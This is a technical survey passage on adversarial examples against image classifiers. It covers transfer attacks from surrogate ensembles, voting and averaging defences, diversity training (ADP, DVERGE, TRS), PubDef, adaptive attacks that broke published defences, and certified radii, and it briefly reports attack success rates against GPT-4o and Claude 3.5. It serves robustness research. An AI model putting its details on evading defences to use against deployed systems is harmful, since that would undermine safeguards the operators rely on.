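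The benchmarks also contradict each other, even with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the same budget. Wang and colleagues found that adding variance tuning to momentum raised the success rate against VGG-16 from 57.9% to 70.8%. In tests by Yu and colleagues, it lowered the rate from 62.0% to 56.9%, and it did worse than momentum alone on 16 of 17 victim models. Different ways of counting successes can't easily explain why variance tuning helped in one benchmark and hurt in the other. The attack settings probably differed, but a reader who saw only one of the two tables wouldn't know that.

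A victim's training matters as much as its design. In the review, where all the basic surrogates were ordinary networks, every ensemble attack fooled the adversarially trained network between 41% and 49% of the time, so the choice of attack seemed to make little difference. But when Awad and colleagues used adversarially trained convolutional surrogates against victims of the same kind, the victims' accuracy fell to 9.0%.

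### Beyond ImageNet

Nearly all these tests also give the attacker an advantage, because the surrogate and target models were both trained on ImageNet. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) removed this advantage in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*. They trained a generator, a network that produces perturbations, using only ImageNet photographs and classifiers, then applied it to seven other datasets without further training. The generator learned to change the surrogate's middle-layer features because these respond more to general patterns than to particular classes.

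The researchers compared a generator trained against VGG-16 alone with one trained against VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169 together. The table also includes their separate results for DenseNet-169. It shows the victims' accuracy under a perturbation budget of 10/255, so lower numbers again mean a stronger attack.

| Dataset | No attack | VGG-16 | DenseNet-169 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
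| CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 57.4% | 72.0% | 55.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.3% | 22.5% | 39.0% | 21.7% |
| STL-10 (everyday objects) | 77.6% | 69.5% | 69.8% | 68.9% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.0% | 90.4% | 86.1% | 85.9% |
| Bird species | 86.8% | 53.0% | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| Car models | 93.4% | 69.9% | 44.5% | 46.5% |
| Aircraft models | 92.1% | 60.3% | 27.8% | 36.9% |

Attacking four surrogates lowered accuracy by 23 or 24 points more than attacking VGG-16 alone on birds, cars and aircraft, but by less than 5 points more on the other datasets. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that ensembles improve transfer to unknown tasks. However, DenseNet-169 alone did as well as the ensemble on birds and better on cars and aircraft, so much of the gain may come from adding one good surrogate. The ensemble's main benefit is that it was close to the best single network on almost every dataset. DenseNet-169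 was a poor choice for CIFAR-10 and VGG-16 for aircraft, and an attacker who knew nothing about the victim could not have known which to use.

When Zhang and colleagues trained generators on images with randomly varied brightness and contrast, using four surrogates instead of one did not help on CIFAR-100. Accuracy after the attack was 20.8% with one surrogate and 22.4% with four. Five repeat runs with one surrogate gave between 21.1% and 21.7%, so the original run was lucky, but the ensemble still did slightly worse than every single-surrogate run.

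The attack hardly worked on STL-10 or SVHN, however many surrogates it used. Image size may be part of the reason, because SVHN and CIFAR images are only 32 by 32 pixels and produce coarser features. The bird, car and aircraft classifiers probably also started from ImageNet weights, as is usual for small datasets. If so, even this test did not fully separate the attacker's data from the victim's.

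### Who decides that an attack worked

Researchers judge attacks on classifiers by comparing labels, which is objective but not always meaningful. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, and an untargeted attack counts as a success even if it only changes the predicted label from one breed to another. When a commercial service uses its own labels, as in the Clarifai trial, people have to judge whether the attack succeeded. Multimodal models answer in sentences, which another language model usually judges.

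Such a judge makes mistakes in both directions. If an attack truly succeeds on a share $p$ of images, and the judge accepts a share $s$ of real successes and a share $f$ of failures, the reported rate is

$$r = s\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

With $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, a true success rate of 10% would be reported as 13.5%, and a true rate of 80% as 73%. Errors of this size raise the reported rates of weak attacks and lower those of strong ones. Running the judge on descriptions of the unaltered photographs would give an estimate of $f$.

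Published results put a rough limit on how often the judge accepts unrelated descriptions. In the 2025 tests of M-Attack with a budget of 8/255, the judge accepted 82 of 100 images for GPT-4o and five for Claude 3.5. If it often accepted unrelated descriptions, it would have accepted more than five for Claude 3.5. False matches therefore can't explain the GPT-4o result, unless the judge treated the two models' descriptions very differently. The similarity threshold affects the success rate far more than false matches do, as M-Attack's results at different thresholds showed.

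## Voting and averaging as a defence

Defenders can combine models too, by averaging their outputs or taking a vote. The usual argument for such a defending ensemble has two premises:

1. An attack seldom fools any one of the models.
2. The models fail independently, so an image that fools one is no more likely than any other to fool the next.

If both premises hold, an attack will rarely fool a majority. Take five models that are each wrong on 20% of the attacked images. The chance that at least three are wrong together is

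$$10 \cdot 0.2^3 \cdot 0.8^2 + 5 \cdot 0.2^4 \cdot 0.8 + 0.2^5 \approx 0.058,$$

or 5.8%. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that, with independent failures, this chance shrinks exponentially as the number of models grows.

Now suppose that 15% of the images fool all five models, while each model's own failure rate stays at 20%. Out of every 100 images, each model then fails on those 15 and on 5 of the other 85. Even if the failures on the other 85 are independent between models, the majority vote is wrong on 15.2% of the images. The table compares the two cases.

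| Models voting | Majority wrong, independent failures | Majority wrong, 15% of images fool every model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 15.2% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 15.0% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 15.0% |

Adding models removes the failures they don't share and leaves the ones they do.

A vote can do worse than its average member. If five models each fail on 20 images out of 100, they make 100 errors in total. The majority is wrong when at least three models fail on the same image, so it could be wrong on as many as 33 images. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows that, in general, a vote's error rate is at most twice its members' average. Doing worse than the best member is more common. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), a test on software that detects network intrusions, voting ensembles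 averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.87 on transferred examples, below some of the single models. Panels of language models can also do worse than their best member, as *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found with a 15-member vote.

### Why attacks find the shared failures

Whether the first premise holds depends on the attack. The defence that won the 2017 contest classified 95.3% of images correctly on average over all the attacks, but only 11.8% against the attack that hurt it most, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*. The highest worst-case score among the defences was 53.6%, from an entry that ranked 24th on average. A model that resists one kind of attack can also be vulnerable to another. In *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026), a ResNet-20 resisted every query-based attack in physical tests,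 but no model fully resisted transferred examples.

Independence is harder still to defend because an attacker chooses the image. Any photograph can be perturbed in many ways, and the attacker needs only one that works. Even if the models failed independently, so that each perturbation had a 5.8% chance of fooling the majority, an attacker who could try 50 unrelated perturbations would have a 95% chance of finding one that worked.

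A surrogate ensemble makes the search much more efficient. Optimising against several models favours perturbations that exploit something the models share, such as the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe. In the example, the attack raises the 15%. A failure rate measured on random noise, or on attacks against one model, is therefore a poor guide to how often a majority will fail.

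Averaging is also weak against an attacker who has the defender's models. A defender who averages logits computes exactly the function that an attacker using logit fusion tries to fool, so the attacker can treat the ensemble as one large network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, tested this with ten ResNet-18 networks. The ensemble was more accurate than its members at every attack strength, but its accuracy fell to about 0% at a budget of 8/255, whether it combined the logits by mean or median.

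Models that share no weakness can still be fooled by the same image. Tramèr and colleagues describe cases in which adversarial examples do not transfer at all. If one classifier uses only the left half of an image and another uses only the right, changing the left half never fools the second classifier. But an attacker can change both halves at once, and a per-pixel budget allows this without reducing the change allowed in either half. *CEAR* (2026), a defence that trains ensemble members to differ, measures transfer by attacking one network at a time, so this test cannot detect the problem.

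*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a majority vote cannot change if more than half of the members individually keep the same answer under every allowed perturbation. Voting can therefore protect the system from a weak minority, but only if most of the models are already robust.

### Counting the votes in the 2016 experiment

Liu and colleagues tested five ImageNet networks on the same 100 images and reported how often each network was right, but not how the five would have voted. Because the images were the same, these figures still limit the possible results of a vote.

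When VGG-16 was held out, the untargeted attack made the other four networks misclassify all 100 images, and VGG-16 classified six correctly. The true label therefore got one vote out of five on those six images and none on the other 94. It never got more than one vote, whichever network was held out.

The targeted attack could also make the attacker's chosen label win the vote. With GoogLeNet held out, the four attacked networks gave the target label to the following numbers of images.

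| Network | Target label given | Target label missed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 90 | 10 |
| ResNet-101 | 87 | 13 |
| ResNet-50 | 83 | 17 |
| VGG-16 | 99 | 1 |

The four networks missed the target 41 times in all. The target can lose its majority only if at least two of them miss it on the same image, which can happen on at most 20 images. The target therefore won at least three of the five votes on at least 80 images, however GoogLeNet voted. For the other held-out networks, the same calculation gives a minimum of between 42 and 71 images with a majority for the target, depending on the network.

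These images were heavily distorted. Their RMSD was 17.8 in the untargeted case and 29.7 in the targeted case, both more than a budget of 16/255 allows.

The attacker also had four of the defender's five models. A defender who used only models outside the surrogate ensemble would be better protected against targeted attacks, because every held-out network gave the target label to fewer than half of the images. Voting would have helped little against untargeted attacks. If five unseen networks each recognised six images out of 100, as VGG-16 did, the true label could win three of the five votes on at most ten images.

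### Combining several weak defences

Defenders can combine defences as well as classifiers, in the hope that each covers the gaps in the others. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested three such combinations against an attacker who knew the whole system:

- **Feature squeezing** runs one classifier on the original image, on a copy with fewer colours and on a smoothed copy. It rejects the image if the three sets of probabilities differ too much.
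- **Specialists+1** has one classifier for all ten digits of MNIST and 20 specialists for subsets of them. It accepts a label with full confidence only if every classifier that can output that label does so.
- **Three detectors**, which separate research groups had designed to recognise adversarial examples, examine each image, and the system rejects it if any of them raises an alarm.

For each dataset, He and colleagues drew 100 test images and kept those the classifier got right. Their attack looked for the smallest change, measured as L2 distance with pixel values between 0 and 1, that produced a wrong label and passed the check. Against specialists+1, it summed the losses of all classifiers that could output the target label, which amounts to loss fusion on the defender's own models. The table gives the average distortion.

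| Combined defence | Images | No defence | Strongest part alone | Full combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Specialists+1 | MNIST | 1.38 | not reported | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | not reported | 0.18 |

The attack succeeded on every image against both feature squeezing and specialists+1. On MNIST, combining the two kinds of squeezing raised the distortion needed by 23.3% over colour reduction alone, and specialists+1 raised it by 81.2% over a single classifier. On CIFAR-10, fooling the combined squeezing defence took less distortion than fooling colour reduction alone. This is odd, because an image that passes the combined check must nearly always fool the reduced-colour copy too. The attack on colour reduction probably did not find the smallest distortion that would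 work, so the percentages are rough.

He and colleagues call the resulting changes imperceptible. This is plausible for the three detectors, where a distortion of 0.18 corresponds to an RMSD below 1 on the 0–255 scale, but doubtful on MNIST, where a distortion of 2.50 corresponds to about 23.

They suggest that combining the detectors added so little because adversarial examples transfer between them. Their figures only partly support this. Examples made against either of two detectors fooled the third more than 90% of the time, but the other four transfer rates were between 18% and 51%. An attacker who optimises against all three detectors at once does not need transfer, and the small distortion this required is stronger evidence that the combination added little. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) reached a similar conclusion about ensembles that classify transformed copies of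 an image, also using attacks designed for the defence.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a more elaborate vote, meant to withstand an attacker who knows about it. Their defence turns a single network into many voters:

1. Stack copies of the image at four resolutions, from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, with random noise, shifts and small colour changes, and train the network on the whole stack.
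2. Attach a simple classifier to each intermediate layer, so that every layer produces its own logits.
3. Combine the logits with a rule called CrossMax. It subtracts each voter's highest logit from all of that voter's logits, then subtracts from each class the highest value that any voter now gives it. The score for a class is the median over the voters, or the third-highest value when the voters are layers.

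For example, suppose two voters give "dog" a logit of 4 and "cat" a logit of 0, while an attack has changed a third voter's logits to 0 for "dog" and 20 for "cat". The mean favours "cat" by 6.7 to 2.7. After the first subtraction, the voters' scores for "dog" and "cat" are (0, −4), (0, −4) and (−20, 0). The second subtraction changes nothing here, and the medians are 0 for "dog" and −4 for "cat", so the one badly fooled voter no longer decides the result.

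The researchers chose layers as voters because an attack on a network's final output left most of its earlier layers still recognising the original object. Attacks on early layers likewise had little effect on late ones. This choice also relies on the independence premise, and the evidence again came from attacks on one voter at a time.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined three layered ensembles, without adversarial training, and tested the combination against AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, at a budget of 8/255. They reported accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10, measured on only 128 images, and 48% on CIFAR-100. The best adversarially trained models on the public leaderboard had 73.7% and 42.7%.

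Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its published code and attacked 100 images from each dataset. The table shows how accuracy fell as they strengthened the attack while keeping perturbations within 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
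| Iterated gradient attack, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Made on a version that averages logits, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging gradients over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also with other settings and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

After AutoAttack, a transfer attack lowered accuracy the most on CIFAR-10, by 21 points, and lowered it by 12 points on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain mean, attacked that model and tested the resulting images on the real defence. The attack worked because CrossMax had mostly hidden the gradients that AutoAttack needed, a problem known as gradient masking, rather than making the classifier itself more robust. They confirmed this with a version of the defence built so that every image had an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one only 60% of the time.

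Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found a serious mistake in the first version of the attack. Each round measured its budget from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255 after 20 rounds. The team behind the attack acknowledged the error, and the figures in the table come from the corrected version.

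Fort's own attack, kept within the budget, left accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. He calls this result preliminary, and he used a stronger model with all 54 layers voting, so it does not contradict the 14% that Zhang and colleagues found. Both figures are far below 48% but well above zero, so the defence provides some robustness. Nobody outside the original team could test the larger models behind the highest claims, because the team had not released them.

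Fort also argues that some successful attacks change what people see. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images with a short list of possible labels, and most people chose the same labels as the model, calling a house a road and the sea a mountain. If this were common, counting every changed label as a failure would understate how well the defence works. But two images and a restricted choice of labels are weak evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations were interpretable.

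### The extra cost to the attacker

Combining models makes attacks harder. Fooling any of the three combinations that He and colleagues tested took more distortion than fooling an undefended classifier, and the ten averaged ResNets resisted small perturbations better than one did. *Multi-attacks* (2023) found a similar effect when one perturbation had to change the labels of 128 images at once. The perturbation succeeded on fewer images as the defender averaged more networks, up to ten.

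An attacker with a tight budget, little computing power or poor surrogates may therefore fail against an ensemble even if they can fool one of its members. The defence also requires more computation, since running ten networks takes ten times as much as running one, for every image, including the harmless ones.

### Rejecting images on which models disagree

A defending ensemble can also return no label when its members disagree. Disagreement is a warning sign even when one label has a majority, and untargeted attacks tend to cause it. When Liu and colleagues made untargeted images on VGG-16, any two networks that were both wrong gave the same wrong label in only 13% to 40% of cases.

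In the targeted test with GoogLeNet held out, the attacker won the vote on at least 80 of the 100 images, but GoogLeNet gave the target label to only 11. VGG-16 gave it to all but one, so the five networks could have agreed on a different label for at most one image. A rule requiring a unanimous vote would therefore have rejected at least 88 images.

Such a strict rule also rejects ordinary photographs. VGG-16 classified only 68.3% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, so all five networks could be right together on at most 68.3% of them. The rule would have rejected or mislabelled at least nearly a third of these harmless images. More accurate classifiers would reduce these errors. A defender can also tolerate some disagreement between the networks, but this lets more attacks through.

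Several defences try to make disagreement a more reliable signal. *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* (2017) trains the models to agree on clean images and disagree on randomly perturbed ones. Its training loss is

$$J = J_e + \lambda J_a,$$

where $J_e$ is the average cross-entropy loss on clean images, $J_a$ measures how similar the models' probabilities are on perturbed ones, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) compares a classifier with a second network trained in a fundamentally different way, and rejects an image if the two assign very different probabilities to the classifier's top label. The reason for using different training is that ordinary classifiers tend to fail together. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations* (2018) offers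 the same explanation for why five ordinary classifiers were worse at detecting adversarial examples than five predictors trained on different representations of the labels.

A targeted attack defeats all such checks if it can push enough voters towards the same wrong label to pass the threshold. An attacker who has the defender's models can do this directly. He et al. did so against specialists+1, and every adversarial example won a unanimous vote and therefore the highest possible confidence. An attacker without the models needs the target label to transfer to nearly all of them. It seldom did in 2016, but targeted transfer has improved greatly since, so a check that would have caught adversarial images from that time may miss newer ones.

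Rejection does not help against an attacker who only wants the system to stop working. An untargeted attack can block an image just by making the voters disagree, and a defender who cannot pass blocked images to a person then loses the use of the classifier until the attack ends.

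## Training models to resist transferred attacks

Voting fails when the models make the same mistakes, but defenders can try to prevent this during training. They can train one model on adversarial examples made with other networks, or train several models together so that they misclassify different images. Some of these methods resist examples made on surrogates but fail when the attacker has access to the defended model, so reported accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used.

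### Adversarial examples from other networks

Ordinary adversarial training uses adversarial examples made using the network being trained. Early efforts on ImageNet used the one-step attack because iterated attacks took too much computation. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found a flaw in training with one-step attacks. It rewards the network for making the attack fail, which the network can do without becoming robust. If the loss curves sharply near each image, the gradient there no longer points towards the directions that would fool the network.

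With a perturbation budget of about 16/255, a one-step attack computed directly on Kurakin and colleagues' adversarially trained Inception v3 caused errors on 26.6% of images, compared with 69.6% for an ordinary Inception v3. But one-step examples made on an ordinary Inception v4 caused the adversarially trained network to misclassify 36.3%. Adding a small random step before computing the gradient raised the direct attack's error rate to 64.8%.

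Ensemble adversarial training adds examples made on other networks whose weights stay fixed, so the network in training cannot weaken them. For each batch, the method:

1. Picks a source at random, either the network in training or one of two or three fixed networks.
2. Replaces half of the images with one-step adversarial examples made on that source, keeping the true labels.
3. Updates the network in training.

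The "ensemble" is the set of sources, and the defender ends up with a single network. The table gives error rates on ImageNet. The last column is the highest error rate among 20 transferred attacks. These attacks were made on three held-out networks, separately and together.

| Network and training | Clean images | One-step attack on the network itself | Strongest transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
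| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, two fixed sources | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, three fixed sources | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, two fixed sources | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

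The best network's error rate was only 7 percentage points higher under transferred attack than on clean images. The method did not give similar protection against an attacker with access to the network itself. Iterated attacks did about as much damage as after ordinary adversarial training, which left Inception v3 with an error rate of 58.3% under an attack of just two steps.

Tramèr and colleagues (2017) also prove a bound on the error under future transferred attacks, provided those attacks are not much stronger on average than the ones used in training. In their tests, iterated attacks transferred worse than one-step attacks, and attacking the three held-out networks together did not help. Stronger attacks soon appeared. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* reports that a momentum attack with Inception v3 as the only surrogate had success rates between 7.8% and 15.2% on three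 networks trained with the 2017 method. Using six surrogates more than doubled these rates. In tests by Lin and colleagues and by Xiong and colleagues, later ensemble attacks that also transformed the image fooled the same three networks more than 80% of the time on average.

### Four ways to make an ensemble's members differ

ADP, GAL, DVERGE and TRS each train several networks together and combine their outputs. They differ in what they try to make dissimilar.

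ADP stands for adaptive diversity promoting and comes from Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*. It works on the probabilities of the wrong classes. Its training loss is

$$\sum_m J_m - \alpha H(\bar p) - \beta \log V^2,$$

where $J_m$ is network $m$'s cross-entropy loss and $H(\bar p)$ is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. To get $V$, remove the true class from each network's probabilities, scale what is left to length one, and take the volume that these vectors span. For two networks, $V^2 = 1 - c^2$, where $c$ is the cosine between the vectors. If both networks consider "dog" the likeliest mistake for a picture of a cat and give the other classes nothing, $V$ is 0. If one favours "dog" and the other "ship", $V$ is 1.

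This should make it harder to push all the networks towards one chosen label. However, an untargeted attack can succeed even if the networks give different wrong labels, such as "dog" and "ship" for an image of a cat.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) introduces the gradient alignment loss (GAL), which penalises the cosine similarity between the networks' gradients with respect to the image. The defender aims to create the gradient conflict that hampers attacks on surrogate ensembles.

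Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, start from non-robust features instead, the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues hold responsible for transfer. Take a picture of a ship, $x_s$, with label $y_s$, and a picture of a dog, $x$. For network $j$, DVERGE looks for a slightly altered ship that produces the dog's values in a chosen layer $f_j^l$:

$$x'_j = \arg\min_z \|f_j^l(z) - f_j^l(x)\|_2^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \|z - x_s\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

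To a person it still looks like a ship. DVERGE then trains every other network $i$ to call it one, by lowering

$$\sum_{j \ne i} J_i(x'_j, y_s).$$

A network that relied on the same dog patterns as network $j$ would misclassify this image, so training pushes it towards different patterns. The new patterns may also be fragile, which helps the networks stay accurate on clean images. The networks take turns, each learning from the images made on all the others.

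Yang and colleagues compared three of these methods, DVERGE, ADP and GAL, on CIFAR-10, using three small ResNets per ensemble and perturbations of up to about 8/255. Only 3% to 6% of the adversarial examples that fooled one DVERGE network also fooled another. The figure was 60% to 70% for ADP and over 80% for two of the three GAL networks. But each example was made against a single network, and an attacker with access to all three can optimise against them together. They acknowledge that DVERGE's robustness to such direct attacks is still quite low, because the method separates the networks' weaknesses without removing them.

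Combining DVERGE with adversarial training gave higher accuracy on clean images and transferred examples than adversarial training alone. The combination did worse against direct attacks with larger perturbations.

### Why dissimilar gradients are not enough

*TRS (2021)*, short for transferability reduced smooth training, keeps GAL's aim of dissimilar gradients but argues that it fails without smoothness. Two networks' decision boundaries can run very close together even when their gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere. If the gradients change quickly, they can also be perpendicular at an image but not a short distance away.

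A simplified version of the argument shows how much each condition contributes. Take two networks F and G whose gradients $g_F$ and $g_G$ have length at most $B$ and a cosine of at most $S$, with $S \ge 0$. Suppose that neither gradient changes by more than $\beta$ per unit of distance, so that a small $\beta$ means a smooth loss. A perturbation $\delta$ of length $\epsilon$ then raises the two losses by a total of at most

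$$(g_F + g_G)\cdot\delta + \beta\epsilon^2 \;\le\; \epsilon B\sqrt{2 + 2S} + \beta\epsilon^2 .$$

The network whose loss rises less gets at most half of this:

$$\epsilon B \sqrt{\frac{1+S}{2}} + \frac{\beta\epsilon^2}{2}.$$

To fool both networks, the attacker has to raise both losses. If the networks' gradients change from identical to perpendicular, $S$ falls from 1 to 0, but the first term shrinks by only 29% and the second stays the same. A defender therefore also needs to keep $B$ and $\beta$ small.

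TRS adds two penalties for each pair of networks:

$$\lambda_a\,|\cos(g_F, g_G)| + \lambda_b \max_{\|\hat x - x\|_\infty \le \delta_0}\big(\|\nabla \ell_F(\hat x)\|_2 + \|\nabla \ell_G(\hat x)\|_2\big).$$

Without the absolute value, training would reward gradients that point in opposite directions, and the researchers think such gradients would make the networks contradict each other. Training with the second penalty searches near the image for the point where the gradients are longest and shortens them there.

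The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker has access to the whole ensemble. Perturbation budgets are fractions of the pixel range, so 0.01 is about 2.6/255.

| Ensemble | One step, 0.02 | 50 steps, 0.01 | 50 steps, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 58.8% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| GAL | 19.2% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| Cosine penalty only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cosine penalty, short gradients at the image itself | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
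| TRS | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

The cosine penalty alone gave 56.1% accuracy after one attack step but no protection against 50 steps. This supports the claim that dissimilar gradients are not enough. The table has no ensemble trained for smoothness alone, so it doesn't show how much the cosine penalty adds. Even TRS misclassified about 85% of the images at a budget of only 5/255.

### How adaptive attacks broke ADP

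An adaptive attack is tailored to a particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reexamined 13 published defences, including ADP, and greatly reduced the accuracy of each. For ADP, they attacked the networks released by its developers, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.01. Each row of the table adds a change to the attack.

| Change to the attack | ADP's accuracy |
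|---|---|
| Original evaluation, ten steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A second attack, started from misclassified images | 5% |
| Several repeats of the second attack | 0% |

Most of the drop came from letting an ordinary attack run until it stopped improving. The original evaluation used several attacks, but three were nearly the same and stopped after ten steps. The second attack starts from a badly distorted image that the ensemble already misclassifies, then moves along the decision boundary towards the original photograph.

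Two other ensemble defences did little better. One gave its networks different tasks and combined their answers with an error-correcting code. Its accuracy at a budget of 8/255 fell from a reported 57% to under 5%. EMPIR took a majority vote among three networks that stored numbers at different precisions. The researchers attacked the average of the three networks' probabilities, which reduced accuracy to 1.5% at the same budget. Attackers use the same averaging, called probability fusion, on surrogates.

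These attacks had full access to the models, so they don't directly measure protection against transfer. *Beware the Black-Box (2020)* points out that black-box attacks should fail if ADP reduces transfer. Yang and colleagues measured high transfer rates between ADP's own networks, which suggests that ADP reduces transfer only slightly.

### PubDef and the choice of attacker

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, gave up on robustness to attackers who have the model. They argue that defending against such attackers costs too much accuracy on clean images, and that companies can keep weights secret and watch for suspicious queries. What those measures cannot stop is an attacker who downloads a public model and hopes that the attack transfers. PubDef therefore assumes an attacker who:

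- can use any public model for the same task as a surrogate
- cannot train or fine-tune a network
- can submit adversarial images, but cannot run a long series of queries

In PubDef, the defender trains one network on clean images and on adversarial examples made in advance with a few public models. The researchers found that how a public model had been trained mattered most, and they sorted the models into four groups: ordinary training, adversarial training with a per-pixel limit on the perturbation, adversarial training with a limit on the perturbation's overall length, and training against image corruptions such as noise. PubDef uses one source model from each group, except on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where it uses three because the researchers found few public models trained with a limit on overall length.

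They tested the result against all 264 combinations of 24 public surrogates and 11 attack methods. The "attacked" columns give accuracy under the most successful combination.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Best adversarially trained network | 85.3% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 32.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
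| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9% | 66.7% | 63.9% | 39.1% | not tested | not tested |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 76.2% | 50.8% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

DVERGE with adversarial training reached 59.6% on CIFAR-10, so neither ensemble method beat the best single adversarially trained network there.

Training used only one attack method and three or four surrogates, so nearly all of the 264 combinations of attack and surrogate were new to the defended network. The strongest of the 264 lowered accuracy more than the combinations used in training did, by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 on ImageNet. The defence generalised well, but the surrogates were not entirely unseen, because the researchers checked their initial choice of training surrogates against every public model and replaced one for CIFAR-100 and one for ImageNet as a result.

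The generalisation also depends on including a source from each type of training. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the source trained with a limit on overall length lowered accuracy by 28.5 points, and leaving out the corruption-trained source lowered it by 31.7. Using 24 sources instead of four raised accuracy under attack by only about a point and lowered accuracy on clean images by about a point.

Surrogate ensembles did surprisingly badly against PubDef. Sitawarin and colleagues averaged the logits of four public models, one from each group. PubDef kept 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest ensemble attack, compared with 88.6% under the strongest single-surrogate attack. However, they tried only three ensembles, which gave 33 ensemble attacks compared with 264 single-surrogate attacks. They also left out attacks designed to handle conflicting gradients, such as AdaEA and the common-weakness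 attack, which might matter when the surrogates are trained so differently.

An attacker who has PubDef's weights can reduce its accuracy to 0%. On CIFAR-10, the Square Attack reduced accuracy to 8.8% with 1,000 queries to the model. Adding random noise to each image raised accuracy under this attack to 79.8%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 96.1% to 88.9%.

PubDef's assumptions also exclude some realistic attackers. For example, LGV needs only a little further training of a public network, and BASES needs only a few queries. The figures above do not cover either attack.

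### Choosing a model at random

A defender with several models can also pick one at random for each image. Suppose model A classifies 95% of images correctly under attack 1 and 50% under attack 2, and model B does the reverse. An attacker who knows that the defender always uses A will choose attack 2, which reduces accuracy to 50%. If the defender chooses between A and B with equal probability, accuracy is 72.5% on average under either attack.

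Sitawarin and colleagues worked out this game for four models, each trained against one of four surrogates. When both sides randomized optimally, the defender's expected accuracy was 73.0%. A single model trained against all four surrogates was at least 90.4% accurate against attacks from each one. Training can raise a model's accuracy on a given attack, while choosing among models at random only averages the accuracies they already have.

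Choosing a model at random for each query also lets an attacker succeed by resubmitting the same image. If an image fools one of four models, a majority vote always rejects the wrong label, but a randomly chosen model gives that label 25% of the time. An attacker who submits the image ten times has a 94% chance of at least one success.

Keeping the choice secret helps little against someone who has all the models. As Tramèr and colleagues (2020) explain, an attacker can average the gradient over many random draws and follow the average. If the defender picks model $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, that average is

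$$\sum_k \pi_k \nabla J_k,$$

which is the gradient of loss fusion with the defender's probabilities as weights.

### Guarantees within a radius

A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation up to a certain size, the certified radius, can change the label of a given image. The guarantee holds for any attack within that radius, whether transferred, direct or not yet invented. It guarantees only that the label stays the same, so a defence can also certify a wrong label.

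The certified radius of a majority vote follows from its members' radii. Suppose five models all classify an image correctly, with certified radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. If the image is perturbed by no more than 0.5, at least three of them will still classify it correctly, so the vote will too. The vote's certified radius is therefore the median, which falls between those of the weakest and best members.

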